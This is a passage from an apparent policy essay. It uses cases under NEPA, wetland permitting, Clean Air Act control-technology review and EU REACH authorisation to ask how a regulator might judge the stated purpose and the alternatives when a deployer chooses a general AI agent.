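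|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no action) | None | None | 544,890 |
| 4 | 2% a year | 15 years | 752,000 |
| 3 and 6 | 2% a year | 20 years | 830,000 |
| 2, 5 and 7 | 2% a year | 30 years | 999,000 |

All six also set aside 87% of the visitor centre's capacity for commercial operators, such as companies that bring cruise passengers by bus. None limited the number of visitors. Katharine Miller, who owns property beside the access road, sued over this without a lawyer. The Forest Service answered that limiting visitors when demand was rising would not meet the purpose.

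In September 2025, Judge Sharon Gleason ruled for Miller on the purpose and the alternatives. The Forest Service had denied that the 2% growth rate was part of the purpose, but its lawyer conceded at the hearing that "projected future visitor use" apparently referred to that rate.

The Forest Service also said that the 2% was an estimate based on data, so it was not a policy choice. Gleason disagreed, because the site could reach a million visitors only if the Forest Service issued more permits to commercial operators. Few cruise passengers were likely to come on their own, since the nearest city bus stop was about a mile and a half from the visitor centre. The Forest Service was therefore treating the result of its own future decisions as a fact it had to plan for.

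The Forest Service's last defence was that the law required it to manage the area for recreation. Gleason accepted this but did not think recreation had to mean as many visitors as possible. Under a regulation, the Forest Service should keep the area substantially in its natural condition, and a limit on visitor numbers might give people a better visit.

There were six options here in addition to taking no action. All six assumed the same growth and differed mainly in how many years of it they allowed for, so a regulator who only counted the options might have wrongly thought the purpose was broad enough. An AI deployer could produce a similar list by comparing general agents from six companies. The regulator has to check that the options differ in the way that matters for the decision, which for AI would include how general the system is and what it can access.

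### Correcting the purpose

Miller asked the court to cancel the Forest Service's decision. Gustafson and Norman (2025), representing the government, argued in *Defendants' Supplemental Brief on Remedy* that the decision should stand while the Forest Service corrected its analysis. The site already had crowds, traffic jams and worn trails, so it needed most of the construction even if visitor numbers never rose. The Forest Service had secured about $25 million and spent about $3 million on design.

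They also suggested a new purpose, which was to improve the site for its existing visitors and "consider if and how increasing visitors to the Juneau area might be accommodated". The alternatives would then cover several growth rates over the same period, instead of one rate over several periods. Because the new wording wouldn't require growth, an option that limited visitor numbers could meet the purpose, although the Forest Service could still choose 2% growth.

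In May 2026 Gleason let the improvement plan stand. She ordered the Forest Service to clarify the plan's purpose and study a range of growth projections, as KTOO reported in *Federal court decides not to scrap Mendenhall Glacier Visitor Center improvement plan* (2026). She agreed there was a "serious possibility" that the agency would reach the same decision again, because the site was already overcrowded.

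The Forest Service may not issue more commercial permits until it tells the court it has complied with the order, according to the Juneau Empire's *Federal court allows Mendenhall Glacier Visitor Center project to proceed after lawsuit* (2026). It must also report its progress every six months until it finishes the new analysis, with the first report due in November 2026.

This remedy separates the parts of the project that depended on the faulty purpose from the parts that did not. A regulator could treat an AI deployment the same way. If a hospital had bought a general agent for a badly defined purpose, the regulator might let the hospital keep using the agent to sort referrals, where the need was clear, but stop it from connecting more accounts until it had compared the alternatives.

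### Narrow purposes that survived

Seventeen days after Gleason's first ruling, the Forest Service won *American Whitewater v. United States Forest Service* (2025) in the Ninth Circuit, having studied far fewer options. It wanted to cut down trees that wildfires had burned on national forest land in 2020 and 2021. The plan covered 400,000 acres in ten Californian forests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Forest Service Plan to Remove Burnt Trees Upheld on Appeal* (2025). Seven environmental groups sued.

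The Forest Service had put safety first in its purpose and had examined only two options in detail: cutting the trees and taking no action. It dismissed other options as inconsistent with that purpose. The judges held that it was reasonable to prioritise safety, even if this narrowed the range of alternatives. They added that courts had repeatedly allowed agencies to consider only two options, as long as they had not overlooked a reasonable alternative.

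One way of going ahead was enough in California, while six were not enough in Alaska. The judges did not compare the two cases, but a plausible explanation is that a purpose is easier to defend when it responds to a problem that exists independently of the proposal. Burned trees can fall on people whether or not the Forest Service approves a project, but the million visitors in Juneau would come only if it issued the permits.

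*American Whitewater* is weak support for any general rule. The environmental groups had conceded that the purpose statement was not unreasonably narrow, and the decision is unpublished, so it generally does not bind later courts.

The groups did show one error. In court, the Forest Service relied on a specialist's report about protected rivers that it had not released during the public comment period. The judges found the error harmless, partly because the groups acknowledged that the report contained the same bare conclusion as the published assessment. If an AI deployer kept its test results private, outsiders would have similar trouble challenging its reasons for excluding an option.

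A statute can also justify a narrow purpose. In *City of Los Angeles v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld a purpose that included meeting passenger demand at an airport terminal. Gleason distinguished this from the Forest Service's superficially similar aim of accommodating every projected visitor. Congress had declared that artificial restrictions on airport capacity are against the public interest, but no statute required the Forest Service to make room for everyone who might want to see the glacier.

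She also distinguished *League of Wilderness Defenders v. U.S. Forest Service* (2012), which concerned a research project in a national forest. The plaintiffs argued that only the existing study plan could meet the purpose. The Ninth Circuit read the purpose less rigidly and noted that some alternatives departed from the plan.

A benefits office might have a statutory deadline for its decisions, which it could cite as the FAA cited its statute. Most private deployers would have no such law to cite. Their purposes come from their own business plans, so their position is closer to Burlington's than to the FAA's.

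### The law since 2023

The agencies in all of these cases worked under regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew in 2025. When the Seventh Circuit decided *Simmons*, those regulations required agencies to consider "all reasonable alternatives", whereas the amended statute requires a reasonable *range* of alternatives.

The change may let agencies study fewer options. Courts judge a decision under the regulations in force when the agency made it, so they will keep applying the old rules to older projects for some time.

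In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided unanimously in May 2025, the Supreme Court also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what goes into an impact statement and to accept choices within a "broad zone of reasonableness". The Court held that an agency may focus on the project in front of it and need not study the effects of separate projects. The test for purposes still applies, but it is now harder for challengers to use.

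*One Year After Seven County* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, examines 44 later decisions that applied the Supreme Court's ruling in substance. Agencies won more than 80% of them. Judges deferred to agencies on the range of alternatives as well as on methods and detail. The firm gives no success rate for the years before the ruling, when agencies may already have been winning most of their cases, so its figure cannot show how much the ruling changed.

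*Miller* was one of the cases agencies lost. Judge Gleason quoted *Seven County* on deference and still found the purpose unreasonable, so an agency can lose on this point even after *Seven County*. But hers is a trial court, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow its ruling.

Deference also affects what happens after an agency loses. Under *Seven County*, a court does not necessarily have to cancel a project because its impact statement was faulty, especially if the agency would probably approve the project again. WilmerHale found that courts have tended to leave approvals in place when the error was limited and cancellation would cause serious disruption. It advises project sponsors that reaching milestones, such as starting construction, can strengthen their case for keeping an approval.

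A drawback of an AI rule that worked this way is that the sooner a deployer put its agent into daily use, the more disruptive it would be to withdraw, and the better the deployer's chances of keeping it after a faulty comparison. A regulator could avoid this by checking the purpose before deployment, or by limiting the agent's access until the deployer had finished the comparison.

NEPA does not require agencies to choose a particular option, so even a challenger who wins gets only a better study. If the Corps had redone its study and found that water from Rend Lake was cheaper and flooded nothing, it could still have approved the dam under NEPA. Only the separate rules on wetland permits, which restrict the choice itself, could have prevented that approval.

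## What changes when the regulator writes the purpose?

Under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, the Army Corps of Engineers issues permits for putting soil, rock and other fill into protected waters. The Corps, not the applicant, decides what a project is for. Guidelines the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 1980 require the Corps to refuse a permit if a practicable alternative would do less harm to the aquatic ecosystem.

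In *Louisiana Wildlife Federation, Inc. v. York* (1985), the Fifth Circuit explained that an alternative is practicable if it is "available and capable of being done" given its cost, existing technology, logistics and the project's overall purposes. Land the applicant does not own can count if the applicant could reasonably obtain it. An alternative may cost somewhat more than the original plan, but not unreasonably more. The Corps judges this mainly by what similar projects normally cost, rather than by the applicant's finances, according to operating procedures that the National Research Council reprinted in *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001).

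### A basic purpose and an overall purpose

The Corps uses two statements of purpose for each project. The basic purpose is the plain function of the activity. A restaurant feeds people and a house shelters them, so neither has to be in a wetland. A marina has to be at the water, so the Corps calls it "water dependent". If an applicant wants to put an activity that is not water dependent in a wetland, the Corps presumes that practicable alternatives exist elsewhere unless the applicant clearly demonstrates otherwise.

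A water-dependent project avoids this presumption but still needs a comparison of alternatives. That comparison often has to be vigorous if, for example, a marina would destroy a bed of sea grass.

The overall project purpose is closer to what the applicant wants, and the Corps uses it to decide which alternatives are practicable. It must be specific enough to define the applicant's needs but leave some alternatives to discuss. For Old Cutler Bay, a development in Florida, the Corps accepted the purpose of building a viable, upscale residential community with a full-size golf course in south Dade County.

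The basic purpose of those homes was only shelter. If the Corps had used that purpose to choose the alternatives, a block of flats in Ohio would have qualified. With only the overall purpose, the Corps would have had no simple way to ask whether homes need to be in a wetland.

The Army Corps of Engineers is responsible for both statements and has a similar rule for the purpose in its NEPA documents. *Purpose and need*, a Corps regulation in force in 2026, allows applicants to offer their own wording and requires that their goals inform the result, but the district engineer, who runs the local Corps office, must exercise "independent judgment".

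### The Plantation Landing resort

In the late 1980s a developer applied to build the Plantation Landing resort on Grand Isle, Louisiana. The plan included 339 condominiums, 398 townhouses, a motel, a restaurant, a café, a bar, shops and a marina. The developer wanted to fill 22 acres of tidal marsh and 37 acres of shallow bay bottom, and called the project a contiguous, fully integrated waterfront resort.

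The Corps' New Orleans district office accepted this description as the purpose. It admitted that there appeared to be other sites for each component. The EPA had proposed alternative designs and sites, but the developer replied that any of them would produce a "disarticulated project". The office then rejected the alternatives because they would not provide a contiguous, integrated resort. It had understood from its superiors that the applicant was the authority on what was practicable.

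The EPA and the Department of Commerce asked for a national-level review. Brigadier General Patrick Kelly answered for headquarters in 1989, in *Permit Elevation, Plantation Landing Resort, Inc*. He objected that the office had in effect let the developer decide whether alternatives existed. The record contained no reason for the resort to be contiguous or fully integrated, or for every part of it to be on the waterfront, except that the developer had proposed it that way. Those conditions could count only if the Corps itself found that the project could not practicably achieve its basic purposes without them.

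The office had also classed the whole resort as water dependent. This made even the convenience store water dependent, because it would stand near a marina. Kelly warned that developers could then pass the test with virtually any building by putting "waterfront" before words such as "home", "motel" or "bar".

The office had argued that the public wanted waterfront homes. Kelly thought this was irrelevant, because strong demand for building on coastal wetlands was a main reason for regulating them. He also thought developers could build on a waterfront without filling a wetland. He relied on a 1976 decision about a resort at Marco Island, Florida, in which the Corps had treated recreational housing as ordinary housing. The basic purpose of the homes was still shelter, even if the residents might enjoy living near the water.

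Kelly told the office to evaluate the resort again, one component at a time:

1. Decide whether the component is water dependent, given its basic purpose. The marina is, but the housing, the motel and the restaurant are not.
2. If it is not, presume that a site on dry land is available.
3. Presume also that the component does not have to be next to the marina, or integrated with it, to be viable.
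4. Give up these presumptions only if the developer rebuts them with clear and convincing evidence.

The presumption in step 3 is aimed at bundling. Kelly took the idea from a case in New Jersey, where the Hartz Mountain Development Corporation wanted to build a shopping centre, an office park and a warehouse distribution centre on one site. The company argued that the three were inextricably related, so an alternative site would have to hold all of them. The Corps rejected this "critical mass theory" and assessed the development as three separate activities. A federal court approved the Corps's approach in 1983.

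Kelly did not order the New Orleans office to refuse the permit. He accepted that some developments may be viable only as a single project, but he treated this as a question of fact for the Corps to settle and document, with the developer's opinion as evidence to consider.

The Corps has not always separated a project's components. In the Twisted Oaks case, a developer wanted to dam a stream to create a recreational amenity for housing on nearby dry land. Headquarters agreed that the dam was water dependent and the housing was not, but it thought the overall purpose had to include both. It defined that purpose as a residential development with a water-related amenity. This wording did not require a dam, so another water-related amenity might have met it.

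### The "what" and "why" of a project

The EPA and Army Corps of Engineers' January 2026 *Joint guidance for clarifying and applying the terms "basic purpose" and "overall project purpose"* confirms that the basic purpose determines whether a project is water dependent, and that the overall purpose is used to evaluate alternatives. It also advises districts to state the "what" and "why" of a project rather than the "how".

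In one example, an applicant proposes to build a "professionally designed championship golf course community" in East County. The agencies consider this purpose too restrictive and suggest a more suitable one that still refers to the East County area. A word like "championship" can exclude plainer courses without changing what people do there. In the benefits office, raising the threshold for drafting replies to match the general agent's score had much the same effect.

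In another example, about a growing city's water, an acceptable purpose is to provide a reliable future supply that meets the projected increase in demand in the Westlake area. The agencies reject a version that obtains the water "by impounding Clear Creek", because it makes the dam part of the purpose. For a similar project in East County, they list alternatives such as groundwater wells, buying water from other suppliers, and using groundwater together with the preferred reservoir. The Corps might have avoided its mistake in *Simmons* if it had started from a purpose like the Westlake one.

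In the benefits office, a general agent is one answer to "how". But it is not always obvious where the "what" ends. The Corps accepted a golf course as an essential part of Old Cutler Bay, while someone else might see the course as a way to help sell the houses. Thomas raised this difficulty in the Toledo case. Section 404 gives the decision to an official who does not profit from the project and must explain the choice, though the difficulty remains.

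### The applicant's commercial aims

A regulator who writes the purpose could also ignore what the applicant is trying to do, but courts have not allowed the Corps to do this. *York* concerned six permits to clear about 5,200 acres of wooded wetlands in Louisiana for farming. The Corps described each applicant's purpose as increasing soybean production or the "net return on assets owned by the company". Soybeans do not need a wetland, so the presumption of alternatives applied.

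Six environmental groups argued that the Corps should have judged the alternatives with environmental protection in mind rather than the landowners' objectives. The Fifth Circuit held that the Corps must take the applicant's objectives into account, and that it would be "bizarre" for the Corps to replace them with a purpose it considered more suitable.

The Corps accepted the landowners' commercial purpose but did not have to accept their most profitable plan. According to the trial judge in *Louisiana Wildlife Federation v. York* (Hunter, 1984), several of the permits barred the owners from clearing land at the lowest elevations, which flooded about once a year, and required them to leave uncleared strips at least 150 feet wide on each side of the streams. The Fifth Circuit noted that the Corps had reduced the owners' profits to protect the environment.

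In 1986, Corps headquarters summarised the ruling for its staff as requiring that the purpose "must be the applicant's purpose and need". The New Orleans office relied on guidance that repeated this when it deferred to the developer of Plantation Landing. Kelly had to explain that headquarters had meant something narrower. Other farmers could probably meet the purpose of supplying the American public with soybeans, but that alone would not bar a permit for this landowner. However, affordable dry farmland that the landowner could buy or rent might well be a practicable alternative.

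For a benefits office considering a general AI agent, a form reader it could buy next month is an alternative, even if the office would rather have the agent. Spare caseworkers at a benefits office in another city don't count as an alternative if the first office cannot use them.

Other courts have questioned applicants' evidence without challenging their aims. In *Hough v. Marsh*, landowners in Edgartown, Massachusetts wanted to fill coastal land for two houses and a tennis court. The Fifth Circuit recalled that the court did not object to that purpose but told the owners to show more clearly that they had no practicable alternative. In *Northwest Environmental Defense Center v. Wood* (1996), a federal court in Oregon respected Hyundai's commercial aims for a semiconductor plant in Eugene.

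Judges also doubt that the Corps knows enough to redesign a business. A federal court in Alabama said in *D'Olive Bay Restaurant v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2007) that the Corps "is not a business consulting firm." An AI regulator would have the same problem. Its staff could ask the benefits office why one system has to do four tasks, but they would know less than the office does about how a letter gets from the mailroom to a caseworker.

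### Two related purposes in Denver

A dispute over a dam near Boulder, Colorado, tested how many aims the Corps may put into one purpose. In 2002, Denver's water utility received a forecast that demand would exceed supply by 2016. It also worried about relying too heavily on its southern delivery system, which served 90% of its customers and was not connected to the northern one. If the southern system failed, many of those customers could run short. The utility proposed raising Gross Dam, in the northern system, by 131 feet.

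The Corps issued the permit in 2017, and environmental groups sued. In 2024 Judge Christine Arguello found that the Corps's framing of the purpose had "unduly constrained the definition of 'practicability'" (Missoula Current, *Judge nixes Army Corps dredge and fill permit for Denver dam*). The following year she cancelled the permit, partly because the Corps needed to redefine the purpose (ELR, *Save the Colorado v. Semonite*, 2025).

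The Tenth Circuit reversed Arguello's decision on September 15, 2026, concluding in *Save the Colorado v. Graham* that the Corps may include a project's "multiple related purposes". By then the utility had finished raising the dam for about $600 million, but Arguello's order had stopped it from filling the enlarged reservoir.

Combining the two aims excludes some options, such as adding water to the southern system, which could have eased the shortage but would have left the utility dependent on that system. The ruling therefore makes it harder to argue that a regulator must always split a purpose into its parts. But the utility had a reason, independent of its choice of dam, for wanting both more water and a more balanced network. The developer of Plantation Landing, by contrast, had given the Corps no reason why the resort had to be contiguous.

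The benefits office could likewise state one purpose that covers both quick replies and a complete record of changes to claimants' files, because neither aim depends on which product it chooses.

### Does the task inherently need a general agent?

A regulator could adapt wetland law's basic-purpose test to AI by asking deployers whether a task inherently needs a general agent. The regulator would first reduce the task to its plain function, so "agentic mail sorting" would become "mail sorting", just as a waterfront restaurant is treated as a restaurant. If a narrower option could in principle perform that function, the regulator would presume that a practicable one exists unless the deployer showed otherwise.

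The four routine tasks in the benefits office would all trigger the presumption that an alternative to a general agent is available. The university that studies how general agents fail would not trigger it, because its research needs those agents as a marina needs access to water.

The regulator could also borrow Kelly's presumption about components and assume that separate tasks do not need the same system. The benefits office might rebut this for sorting and drafting, where errors can build up between separate tools. If a trial on real letters showed that only the general agent reached the threshold, and better tools were not available at a reasonable cost, the office would have a good case for using one system for both tasks, but not for using it to book appointments as well.

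The overall purpose would still protect the office from unrealistic alternatives. A tool that took a week to answer each letter would fail a one-day requirement. A custom system that cost far more than offices normally pay for such work would not be practicable, even if it was safer.

Under this presumption, if nobody had studied an alternative, that would count against the applicant, whereas the landowners in *Simmons* had to sue over an unstudied alternative. The benefits office could no longer win by leaving the combination off its list.

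### Where the comparison with wetlands fails

The basic purpose of a restaurant has not changed since 1980, and neither has the answer to whether it needs to be in a wetland. The answer for an AI task depends on which products exist. A narrow tool for the office's unusual requests might not exist today but could go on sale in the spring, so a regulator would have to date its findings and revisit them, which the Corps does not have to do for restaurants.

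The word "inherently" is also a problem, because its effect depends on whether human staff count as an alternative. People answered letters and booked appointments long before general agents existed, so if staff count, almost no office task inherently needs an agent. The presumption would then apply to nearly every deployment, and most of the argument would be about cost and speed. If staff don't count, the regulator excludes what may be the safest option. It would probably be better to count them and consider cost and speed under the overall purpose, but this would be more work for deployers and regulators than one would expect from such a simple question.

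Regulators also know less about the harm in AI cases than in wetlands cases. The presumption for wetlands rests on a judgement that most of them serve valuable ecological functions, and moving a restaurant to dry land usually spares the marsh. Replacing a general agent with four tools might reduce the damage that any one error can do, but it might also give four suppliers access to claimants' files. Section 404 bars a permit only if the alternative would do less harm, and an AI rule would need the same condition. Even if regulators presume that narrower options exist, they should not assume that those options are safer.

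A presumption also needs a boundary, and even for wetlands that boundary is hard to settle. In 2023 the Supreme Court greatly reduced the wetlands the act covers. An Army official announced in March 2026 that the Corps was "getting out of the business of regulating wetlands", but it was still issuing permits a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Army Corps Wetlands Permitting Continues After Promise to Quit* (2026). That month the White House ordered the agencies to revise the standards for section 404 permits to increase the housing supply, according to NAWM's *Table of Policy Changes Underway*. In September, EPA (2026) and the Army asked for comments on further wording for the definition of the waters the act protects.

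Generality is a matter of degree, so a regulator would have to decide whether a leading model with access to one inbox is a general agent or a narrow tool. Because Relins and Birks's test is based on the model, it would apply the presumption to different products than a test based on permissions would.

The Corps also sees an application before anyone starts digging, and it can refuse the permit. But a dental practice can subscribe to a general agent in an afternoon without asking a regulator. Unless the law required such deployers to submit their plans first, they would write the purpose themselves, and a regulator might not read it until something had gone wrong.

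## How much of an applicant's design must be taken as given?

Even a regulator who reviews the stated purpose before deployment has to decide how much of the deployer's plan to treat as part of that purpose. A benefits office that wants AI to draft replies to claimants could describe the need as generating text, answering letters or keeping claimants informed. All three descriptions are true, but each allows a different set of alternatives. Chemists, air pollution regulators and judges have had to choose between similar descriptions.

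### Three levels of function

When a law restricts a chemical, the firms that use it tend to look for a similar molecule that works in the same process, but similar molecules often have similar hazards. *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution* (Tickner, Schifano and colleagues, 2015) recommends starting from what the chemical is for, which it describes at three levels. The chemical function is what a molecule does because of its structure. The end-use function is what it contributes to a particular product or process, and the service is the broader result that someone wants.

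Thermal paper, which many shops use for receipts, may contain bisphenol A (BPA). The BPA gives protons to a dye, which then shows colour. Bisphenol S also donates protons and could replace BPA, but the two are so alike that bisphenol S may mimic oestrogen about as strongly. The table applies the three levels to this example and to the benefits office, although Tickner and colleagues wrote only about chemicals.

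| Level | BPA in receipts | AI in replies to claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or model function | Give protons to a dye. Substitute: another proton donor | Generate text from a letter and a file. Substitute: another language model |
| End use | Print a receipt. Substitute: a printer that uses ink | Give the caseworker an acceptable draft. Substitute: standard letters that ordinary software fills in |
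| Service | Give the customer a record of the sale. Substitute: an emailed receipt | Tell claimants where their claim stands. Substitute: an online status page or a text message |

An office that works only at the first level will compare one language model with another, and a general agent may well do best. At the third level, the office might notice that many people write only to find out whether a form has arrived, which an automatic text message could tell them. It can also ask at this level whether anyone needs the function at all. Tickner and colleagues give the example of triclosan, an antimicrobial in hand soap, which may be unnecessary in most cases because ordinary soap and water may be enough.

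Metal workshops show why the level matters. When regulations restricted some chlorinated solvents, firms that used them to remove grease looked for other solvents with similar performance and cost, many of which were similarly toxic. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute started instead from the need to get grease off metal parts, so it could consider water-based cleaning, ultrasonic cleaning, and ways of cutting the metal that left no grease to remove.

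Functional substitution, which looks for other ways to do what a chemical does, can add many options. *The PFAS roadmap* (2026) describes a database that uses this approach to list alternatives to PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Only 162 of its 530 entries are other chemical substances. The rest are materials, products, processes and technologies, so a search for substitute chemicals alone would have missed more than two-thirds of the list. The listed alternatives are not necessarily safer than PFAS or good enough for every use.

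*Integrate & balance aspects for safe and sustainable innovation* (2025) advises firms not to rule out options too early because of doubts about feasibility or market availability. It also advises them to be suspicious of obvious drop-in replacements. For a general agent, that replacement would be another company's general agent.

Alternatives are harder to compare at higher levels, however. A chemist can compare the toxicity of two molecules fairly directly, but a new industrial process may replace a toxic hazard with a physical one. The benefits office can test two language models on the same hundred letters, but to compare either model with a clearer claim form, it would have to estimate how many people would stop writing in.

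The options also depend on who is choosing. A company that makes food cans has few replacements for the BPA in the lining, but the food processor that buys the cans might be able to use different packaging. In the benefits office, the mailroom manager can replace a drafting tool but probably can't redesign the claim form. If the manager writes the purpose, the office might never consider redesigning the form.

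It also matters whose benefit counts as the service. *An Overview of Potential Alternatives for the Multiple Uses* (2025), a study of PFAS, defines the service as the overall benefit to society. A deployer is more likely to describe the benefit to itself, such as "cut the hours staff spend on letters", which the office could achieve by sending worse replies.

Tickner and colleagues acknowledge a tension between broad and specific descriptions of a function, but they don't tell regulators which to use. Under US air pollution law, that choice has had to be made permit by permit.

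### The rule against redefining the source

In parts of the United States that meet national air quality standards, a company needs a Clean Air Act permit before it builds a major source of pollution. It must show that it will use the best available control technology for each regulated pollutant. The Ninth Circuit's *Helping Hand Tools v. USEPA* (2016) sets out the method that EPA has used since 1990:

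1. List all available controls.
2. Remove those that are technically infeasible.
3. Rank the rest by how well they reduce pollution.
4. Examine their energy, environmental and economic effects, starting with the most effective control.
5. Choose the most effective control that remains.

The act counts "clean fuels" as a control, so the list could in principle include burning a different fuel. EPA limits this with a rule that it need not consider options that would "redefine the source", which roughly means completely redesigning the plant. For example, a company that wants to build a coal plant does not have to consider building a nuclear one.

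Less extreme cases are harder to decide. Prairie State Generating Company wanted to build a coal plant beside a mine in southern Illinois. The mine's coal was high in sulphur, and cleaner coal would have had to come a long way by rail. EPA treated the use of the mine as inherent in the project and did not consider low-sulphur coal as an alternative. In 2006 the Environmental Appeals Board, which hears permit appeals inside EPA, agreed.

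The dispute was about how broadly to describe the project's purpose. If the purpose was simply to produce electricity, a nuclear plant would count as an alternative. The opponents argued that the purpose was to produce electricity from coal, which would make low-sulphur coal an alternative. The Board accepted the narrowest description, producing electricity from this mine's coal, which excluded both.

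The Seventh Circuit upheld the permit in *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2007) but thought the case was borderline. Switching to another kind of coal would normally be a change of control technology, but moving from a plant beside its mine to one that brings in coal from far away was a change of design. The court let EPA draw this line, within reason, because EPA had invented the distinction. The court worried that otherwise a permit application would become "a Sisyphean labor", since opponents could always think of one more option.

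The same court had been less lenient with the Army Corps in *Simmons*, ten years earlier. The cases involved different statutes. The Corps had also never examined separate water sources, whereas EPA had considered other coal supplies in broad terms before deciding they were outside the project.

### Separating the purpose from the design

The Ninth Circuit adopted a two-step test from the Board's decisions. The applicant first defines the project's "end, object, aim or purpose". The purpose must be objectively discernible, and the applicant must have reasons for it independent of air permitting. EPA then takes a "hard look" at the design to decide which features are inherent in the purpose and which the applicant could change to reduce pollution without disrupting its basic business purpose.

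The applicant in *Helping Hand Tools* was Sierra Pacific, a timber company with a mill in Anderson, California. The mill produced 160,000 tons of dry wood waste a year, but its old boiler could burn only 60,000. Sierra Pacific wanted a new boiler that could burn 219,000 tons a year to dry timber and generate 31 megawatts of electricity. The new boiler would use natural gas only for startup, shutdown and steadying the flame, and gas would supply no more than 10% of its fuel.

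Helping Hand Tools, the group that challenged the permit, said the project's purpose was only to make steam and electricity, which would have made both solar power and more natural gas alternatives. The court accepted that the company also wanted to burn its own wood waste. That made solar power as irrelevant as the nuclear plant had been in the coal case, but gas was a closer question because the boiler would already use some.

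Under EPA's guidance, if an applicant already plans to use a cleaner fuel somewhere in the design, using more of it should go on the list unless that would disrupt the business purpose. The court found that using more gas would disrupt Sierra Pacific's purpose, because the company would burn less of its waste. The new boiler could burn more waste than the Anderson mill produced, but the record indicated that all the company's mills together produced more than the boiler could take.

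An AI regulator could adapt this guidance for a general agent that already uses a narrower component. For example, if the benefits office's agent passes simple forms to a separate form reader, the regulator would ask why the form reader could not handle most of the other forms too. The office would have to explain what it would lose by using the form reader for them.

The Board's rule on cost would also be useful here, because many deployers want an agent because it is cheap. The Board does not let an applicant define the purpose in order to save money, but it does consider cost in the fourth step, alongside the environmental effects. Under the same rule, the office could not exclude a narrow tool at the start by making "cheapest" part of the purpose, though it could argue later that the tool cost too much for the risk it avoided.

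### Does the rule protect whatever the applicant designed?

Opponents of the Illinois plant warned that any company could escape the rule by writing its preferred fuel into the purpose. The Board answered that EPA still has to take a hard look, and it has sent permits back when this did not happen. The Ninth Circuit summarized one such case, in which Northern Michigan University had settled on a particular mix of wood and coal for a campus heating plant "without any logic or data to justify the choice". In the Cash Creek case, natural gas was a secondary fuel, and the record did not justify the claim that using only gas would redefine the project. The Desert Rock permit failed because the agency had excluded a technology that the applicant had considered in its application.

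These cases show that the hard look has some force. But the fault in each was largely poor explanation, so an applicant who documented the same design better might have kept it.

More worryingly, a footnote in *Helping Hand Tools* records that Sierra Pacific admitted capping natural gas at 10% to avoid limits on nitrogen pollution under another air rule. That reason was not independent of air permitting, and the court said the Board had been wrong to accept it. The judges called the error "troubling" but harmless, because they had already accepted that the plant's purpose was to burn wood waste, and gas was incidental to that.

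The environmental lawyer Jaffe (2016) wrote in *Other Sources Should Be So Lucky* that the ruling gave biomass plants some protection but would not reassure operators of other types of facility. Wood waste does differ from coal. A sawmill produces waste whether or not it builds a boiler, and has to do something with it, so Sierra Pacific was solving a problem it already had. Prairie State's coal could have stayed in the ground, but the company made the dirtier fuel inherent to its design by choosing to build beside the mine.

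The coal case is the more dangerous precedent for AI. Suppose the benefits office rents its email, calendar and file storage from one software company, which then adds a general agent to the package. The office could say that its purpose is to use the agent that comes with its existing software, and that a separate form reader would be a redesign. Integration may have advantages, but the office should have to show them in the comparison. Otherwise, a supplier could exclude competitors by bundling an agent with its other software.

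A May 2026 EPA proposal would leave the wording of the test alone but could affect how it works. It would let developers begin some construction before they have an air permit, as long as what they build emits nothing. Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) explains that the substantive requirements for polluting equipment would stay the same. But a company that had already prepared a site for one design would have more reason to resist changing it.

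The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision gave judges, rather than agencies, the lead in interpreting ambiguous statutes, as E&E News explained in *Chevron's demise buoyed a Sierra Club win in Detroit smog case*. *Does Loper Bright Apply to the Clean Air Act*, an article in a Yale journal, argues that the decision may not cover most rulemakings under the act, because Congress gave them a separate judicial review provision. But a permit for one plant is not a rulemaking, and the Ninth Circuit reviewed Sierra Pacific's permit under the general statute that *Loper Bright* interpreted. A court today might decide for itself what "clean fuels" means and still defer to EPA on whether burning more gas would disrupt a particular project.

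### Broad uses and claimed performance needs in EU law

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, puts more of the burden on the applicant. Firms need the European Commission's authorisation to use certain substances of very high concern. If a firm cannot show that it adequately controls the risk, the Commission may authorise the use only when the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

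This depends on a clear description of the use. *Identifying non-essential uses to phase out substances of very high concern* (2024) found that applications often used several names for the same technical function. One used both "surfactant" and "emulsifier" without making clear whether these were different functions. When the function is unclear, a regulator cannot easily check for alternatives to it.

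In 2016 the Commission authorised a supplier, DCC Maastricht, to sell two lead chromate pigments for uses that included industrial paint, plastics and road markings. The pigments are yellow and red and can cause cancer. Other companies had said that safer pigments were already on the market, and the Commission was not certain that every use lacked an alternative. It therefore granted the authorisation on the condition that customers use the lead pigments only where nothing else could provide the performance they needed, in qualities such as colour, opacity or resistance to weather.

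Sweden sued, and in 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in *Sweden v Commission* (T-837/16). The court took the condition as a sign that the Commission had not finished examining the alternatives itself. The Commission had in effect left the question to the pigments' buyers. In 2021 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the annulment in *Commission v Sweden* (C-389/19 P).

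The General Court also said that a firm that cannot use an alternative available to others may still get an authorisation, but must submit a plan for switching. This usefully takes account of the applicant's circumstances without accepting them permanently. If other benefits offices already ran a safe combination of narrow tools and this one could not because of its old filing system, a regulator could allow the general agent for two years while the office replaced that system.

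The Commission made a similar mistake with chromium trioxide, a cancer-causing substance that many firms use in metal plating. A group of suppliers applied on behalf of their customers and described the uses very broadly, such as "functional chrome plating". In 2020 the Commission limited the authorisation to cases that needed at least one "key functionality", such as hardness or resistance to wear or corrosion. Almost anyone who plates metal wants at least one of these, and wanting hardness does not show that only chromium trioxide can provide it.

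The European Parliament challenged the decision, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled most of it in *Parliament v Commission* (C-144/21) because the Commission had not properly established either the risks to workers or the absence of alternatives across such broad uses. The court left the authorisation in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could decide again.

Before approving a general agent to answer claimants' letters, an AI regulator would do better to ask which letters need qualities such as "flexibility" or "natural language", and what happens to a claimant when one is missing, than to rely on a general test or a list. Approving the agent "only where a narrower tool would not be adequate" would leave the comparison to a caseworker who has forty letters to answer and already has the agent open. A list of required qualities would be no better, because nearly every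 office task could use some of each.

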